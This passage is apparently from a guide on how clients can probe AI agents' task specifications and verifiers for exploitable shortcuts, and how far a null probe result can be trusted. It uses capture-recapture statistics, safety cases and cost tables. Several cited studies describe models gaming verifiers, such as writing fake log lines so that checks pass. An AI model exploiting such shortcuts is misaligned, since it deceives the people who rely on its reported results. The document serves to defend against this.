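| The agent gets internet access or more files | Model B never searched there |
| Somebody edits the specification or the verifier | Nobody has probed the new version |
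| The shops start opening in the evening | The sample days no longer resemble live use |

Retries are easy to overlook because they leave the specification unchanged. Suppose Model B and the agent are equally likely to find a shortcut on each attempt. If Model B makes 60 attempts and the agent makes one, the chance that Model B misses the shortcut and the agent finds it is at most 0.6%. If the agent can make 50 attempts, the maximum rises to 22%.

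Safety engineers deal with such changes by limiting how long an approval lasts. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts to AI a method that six British industries use. The developer presents a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The argument covers a fixed period, which can be extended only after a reassessment. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking the argument and to revoke the approval if new evidence undermines it. The retailer can do this on a small scale by putting an expiry date and the table above under its statement.

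### How researchers word null results

Wang and colleagues call two repaired benchmarks "patched to unhackable". They could have written instead that BenchJack, running on Claude Code, found no exploit for either one after at most three rounds of repair. That would still be a good result, and other researchers could see from it what to try next, such as a different prober.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* words its main result more carefully. It reports 201 tasks on which Claude Opus 5 failed in three attempts without seeing the verifier. This wording specifies the attacker, what it could see and how many attempts it made. The label "robust" is less careful, because anyone who sees it without the paper's caveats will probably take it for a guarantee. The label "three failed attacks" would be more precise and almost as short.

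The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, warns that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". It explains that red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. The outcome can also depend on who is on the team, its instructions, how many rounds of attack it makes and which tools the model can use. The retailer's statement covers most of these points. The warning is correct, but a good probe that finds nothing is still evidence of lower risk.

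How much a client may claim also depends on how rare a problem it wants to exclude. Kaur works this out for tests of harmful answers. If a risky model would give harmful answers to 1% of requests and an acceptable one to half as many, 520 requests without a harmful answer support a tenfold shift in the odds toward safety. If the risky rate is 0.01%, the same result supports only an upper bound of about one harmful answer in 174 requests. Kaur recommends publishing that bound instead of writing that the test produced no harmful answers. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials. Readers therefore cannot weigh many published null results, however good the testing was.

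### Estimating the rest from the finds

Probers that do find shortcuts provide information about how many they missed. Suppose prober A finds 12 shortcuts and prober B finds 10, and 6 of them are the same. B has found half of A's 12. If B finds half of all shortcuts, its 10 finds are half the total, so there are 20. In symbols:

N = (n_A × n_B) / m = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of shortcuts each prober found, and m is the number both found. Together the probers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 shortcuts, so about 4 remain. This method is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones appear in the next catch. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes how software teams use it to decide whether they can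 stop inspecting a document.

The calculation uses the number of problems found only by A, only by B and by both, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out, so someone has to decide when two finds are the same. If a stricter reader accepts only 3 of the 6 matches, the estimated total doubles to 40. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a judge model to group failures by how developers would mitigate them. A similar rule suits probing, where two finds would count as one shortcut if a single repair would fix both.

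The estimate also assumes that B is as likely to find a shortcut A missed as one A found. This assumption fails when the two probers have the same blind spots. For example, the specification might have five easy shortcuts, which each prober finds 90% of the time, and five hard ones, which each finds 5% of the time. On average, each prober finds 4.75 shortcuts, and the two have about 4.06 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 5.6, and the probers have already found 5.4 between them. The client would conclude that almost nothing is left, although about 4.6 shortcuts remain on average.

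Probers with opposite strengths are the best combination for finding shortcuts, but they cause the reverse error, an overestimate of the total. Suppose there are 20 shortcuts, half involving stored answers and half involving scheduling. One prober finds 95% of the first group and 5% of the second, and the other does the opposite. Each finds 10 on average, with about one in common, so the formula gives a total of roughly 105, even though together they have found about 19 of the 20. A client who sees little overlap can't tell whether many shortcuts remain or the probers complement each other well.

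More probers improve the estimate, and *Predicting Defect Content* puts the minimum at four. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the available models by whether some bugs are harder to find than others and whether some testers are better than others. In its worked example, six batches of test reports contain 12 different bugs, and its estimator predicts 24 in all. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a formula based on work by the statistician Anne Chao:

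N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

S is the number of different items found, f₁ is the number found exactly once, and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. In the bug example, S = 12, f₁ = 7 and f₂ = 2, so the estimated total is 19. This formula tends to underestimate, so the client should read the result as "at least 7 remain". The same records suggest that 7 or 12 bugs are still missing, and neither figure includes bugs that no tester could have found.

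### The chance of something new

A related method estimates the chance that the next attempt will turn up something nobody has seen. It's named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. If f₁ things have appeared exactly once in n observations, the estimate is:

U = f₁ / n

The reason is that an observation would have been new to someone who had seen the other n − 1 if it shows something that appears in none of them, and this is true of f₁ of the n observations.

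Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies this to fuzzing by treating test inputs as specimens and the program's behaviors as species. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 50 paths through the program have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 0.005%. An input that exposed a new vulnerability would also count as a discovery, so the chance of finding one is at most about 0.005%. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate provides such a limit even if the fuzzer has found no errors. This works because the method counts all the program behavior the fuzzer observes, not just bugs.

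A client can do something similar by sorting the prober's failed attempts into approaches. Suppose 200 failed attempts used 40 approaches, 6 of which the prober tried only once. The chance that the next attempt brings something new, including a first success, is then about 3%. This adds little as a limit on the chance of success, since 200 independent failures already give an upper bound of 1.5%. It is more useful for deciding whether to continue. If 150 of the 200 attempts had used approaches tried only once, about three in four attempts would still have been producing new ideas when the prober stopped, and the client should have let it continue. If only two had, the prober was mostly repeating itself, and the money would be better spent on a different prober.

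These figures need some caution because a fuzzer can draw its inputs from a fixed random process, while a good prober learns from each failure and may next try something unlike its previous attempts. The result also applies only to that prober, not to the agent.

A company that delegates many similar jobs can avoid the second problem by studying its agent's deliveries. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tests the same formula on simulated users who run into defects. With 25 encounters, the estimated chance of meeting an unseen defect averaged 29.3%, and the true chance was 27.7%. The average estimate was at or above the true chance for every sample size. If the company closely inspects 200 deliveries and finds five kinds of shortcut exactly once each, the chance that the next delivery contains a new kind of shortcut is about 2.5%, provided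 the inspectors recognize shortcuts when they see them.

Testers also tend to stop when the figure looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence limit too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* offers an "anytime-valid" limit, which remains correct however often they check it and whenever they stop.

### When every probe finds nothing

If neither A nor B finds a shortcut, capture-recapture requires dividing zero by zero. A common correction, named after Chapman, avoids this:

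N = (n_A + 1)(n_B + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The corrected formula gives 19.4 for the earlier counts of 12, 10 and 6, close to the original 20. With three zeros it gives 0, whether the specification is flawless or has 50 shortcuts that both probers missed. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's guide to working with AI, applies the correction to two reviewers who found 0 and 12 problems. The result is 12, the number already found, because a reviewer who finds nothing provides no information about what the other one missed.

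When the prober finds no shortcuts, Chao's formula also gives 0, and so does f₁/n if the client counts only shortcuts. The client can still use f₁/n by counting all the approaches the prober tried, but the resulting bound applies only to the same prober's next attempt. A client who has only null results has to estimate the detection probability by planting shortcuts and checking how many the prober finds.

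Repairs destroy the information these methods need, so a client who wants an estimate of the missed shortcuts should have at least two probers, and preferably four, examine the first version separately before anyone repairs it. The overlap between the shortcuts they find gives a rough idea of how many they all missed. Those shortcuts will remain even when later probes find nothing, unless a repair happens to close them.

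### Keeping up with the agent

To be useful, a prober only has to find the shortcuts that the agent would find. Clymer and colleagues make a comparable assumption in their argument that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A red team lists ways the system or its users could cause one, devises test tasks that any of these would require, and shows that the system fails the tests even after training for them. The argument depends on the red team being "sufficiently competitive with users and the AI systems" at thinking of strategies.

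They acknowledge that this premise is hard to justify, since no red team will think of everything. Users may, for example, connect a model to software that makes it more capable than it was in the tests. The developer could argue that such improvements will be too small to matter, or could watch for them and reassess when they appear.

The retailer is in an easier position because it chooses the agent. It can probe with the agent's own model, let the prober read the verifier, and give it 100 attempts for each one the agent will make. It can then plant shortcuts to test whether the prober uses these advantages well. The probe should also include some ordinary attempts at the task, since a model told to cheat may never consider the afternoon job.

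Two common situations undermine the premise. A client may want to use an agent that is more capable than any available prober. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* gives its weaker prober the verifier's source code to make up for this, but when Opus 5 had the code too, it still beat the hardened Terminal-Bench verifiers in 63.1% of attempts. Or a company may use one specification many times. Clymer and colleagues point out that users together may search harder for a system's weaknesses than its evaluators did. If agents make 1,000 attempts at a task that a prober attacked 100 times, the chance that they find a shortcut the prober missed can be as high as 72%.

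Kaur suggests another check on safety arguments. Each piece of evidence can shift the odds only so far, so an argument must be unsound if the confidence placed in its conclusion exceeds what all its evidence together could justify. Kaur is not sure this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative reasoning, but it works for a single probe. With d = 0.8, a null result lowers the odds of a shortcut by a factor of 5. A client who starts at even odds and ends up 99% sure there is no shortcut has lowered them by a factor of 99, so other evidence must supply the remaining factor of about 20.

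### Protection that does not depend on the prober

Separating the verifier from the agent blocks many shortcuts that no one has thought of yet. Wang and colleagues provide a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers, much of which also suits a private client. The verifier should run outside the agent's container, and the client should copy the delivery out before inspecting it. The agent should not be able to read the reference answers and should have only the permissions the task requires.

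*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* tested this on Terminal-Bench by running the full loop of attack and repair with and without a separate container for the verifier. Opus 5 then attacked the results using a list of published exploits. It succeeded in 5.2% of attempts when the verifier had its own container and in 82.0% when it did not, even after fifteen rounds of probing and repair. Separation does not help with the afternoon job, which never touches the verifier.

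Some deliveries are also harder to fake than others. In the SETA task about managing processes, the original verifier checked a log for lines showing that the worker processes had shut down, and the prober wrote those lines itself. After the repair, the verifier monitored the processes themselves as they started and stopped, so the prober had to work harder to imitate them. The retailer can ask for correct reports for days that have not happened yet, which are even harder to fake because no agent can store them in advance.

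The retailer could have caught the afternoon job by running the old and new jobs side by side for two weeks and comparing their reports. If one day in five has an evening sale, the chance that two weeks pass without one is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. The comparison then has about a 96% chance of exposing the faulty schedule, even if nobody has thought about schedules. It takes three more hours of computing per night. It works less well for rare conditions. If only one day in 30 has an evening sale, the chance of missing the fault is 62%, and a fault that appears only when the accounts close at the end of the year would almost certainly be missed.

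The client can limit the damage from faults that nothing catches in time. The retailer can keep the old job ready to run, store the raw sales data so that it can redo any report, and give the new job permission to change only the report.

### What a missed shortcut costs

Suppose the retailer considers delegating a second task, moving ten years of customer records to a new system and deleting the originals. Delegating either task saves $5,000. For both, the chance that a shortcut exists is 50%, the probe has d = 0.8, and the agent uses an existing shortcut 30% of the time. The residual risk is then 15% without a probe and 5% after a null result.

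A shortcut in the sales report would cost $2,000, because the retailer would notice the wrong figures and redo the reports. Losing the customer records would cost $2 million. The retailer could also keep the original records for 90 days and restore them for $20,000. If there is a 99% chance that somebody notices a fault within that time, a shortcut that loses the customer records would cost $39,800 on average.

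| Task | Average cost of a shortcut | Expected loss without a probe | Expected loss after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report | $2,000 | $300 | $100 |
| Records, originals deleted at once | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Records, originals kept for 90 days | $39,800 | $5,970 | $1,990 |

The sales report is worth delegating even without a probe, because the expected loss is far below $5,000. Moving the records and deleting the originals at once is not worth delegating even after a null result. The retailer would need a probe with a d of at least 99.2% to justify it, and even a claim of 99% requires finding 299 planted shortcuts without a miss. Keeping the originals lowers the expected loss far more than the probe does, and the null result changes the decision only when the originals are kept.

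The decision in that case depends on the 99% chance of noticing a fault within 90 days. If the chance were only 90%, the expected loss after a null result would be $10,900, and the retailer should keep the task. A backup helps only if somebody checks the new records before the backup expires.

Other industries build this reasoning into their rules. Clymer and colleagues cite the International Civil Aviation Organization, which grades risks by likelihood and severity and accepts only very low likelihoods for the most severe ones. They recommend the same for AI. A client could adopt a simple version by counting a null result toward approval only if it can undo the work.

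### Cheap protection and false confidence

One argument for routine probing is its low price. The hardening loop cost an average of $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task in model use, and it removed most of the shortcuts that Opus 5 could find without seeing the verifier. Even for the sales report, a probe pays for itself. If there is at most one shortcut, and the retailer closes it whenever the probe finds it, the expected loss falls from $300 to $60. Most of the shortcuts that probes find are ordinary, such as answers left where the agent can read them, and a client who doesn't look for these takes an unnecessary risk.

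However, a clean report might make people careless about everything else. The table shows the chance that a shortcut reaches live use undetected, assuming that running the old and new jobs side by side would catch 90% of the shortcuts the agent uses.

| What the retailer does | Chance of an undetected shortcut |
|---|---|
| Runs the jobs side by side, no probe | 1.5% |
| Gets a null result and skips the comparison | 5% |
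| Gets a null result and runs the jobs side by side | 0.5% |

A retailer that skips the comparison because the probe found nothing is worse off than one that never probed. It is unclear how often clients do this, because the experiments on probing measure how models behave, not how people respond to the results. But it is plausible, since the comparison takes two weeks and the null result is available the same afternoon.

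Both sides can be right about the same probe, because it lowers the risk if the client keeps its other checks but raises it if the probe replaces a better one. The retailer can protect itself by deciding before the probe starts to run the two jobs side by side for two weeks, whatever the prober reports.
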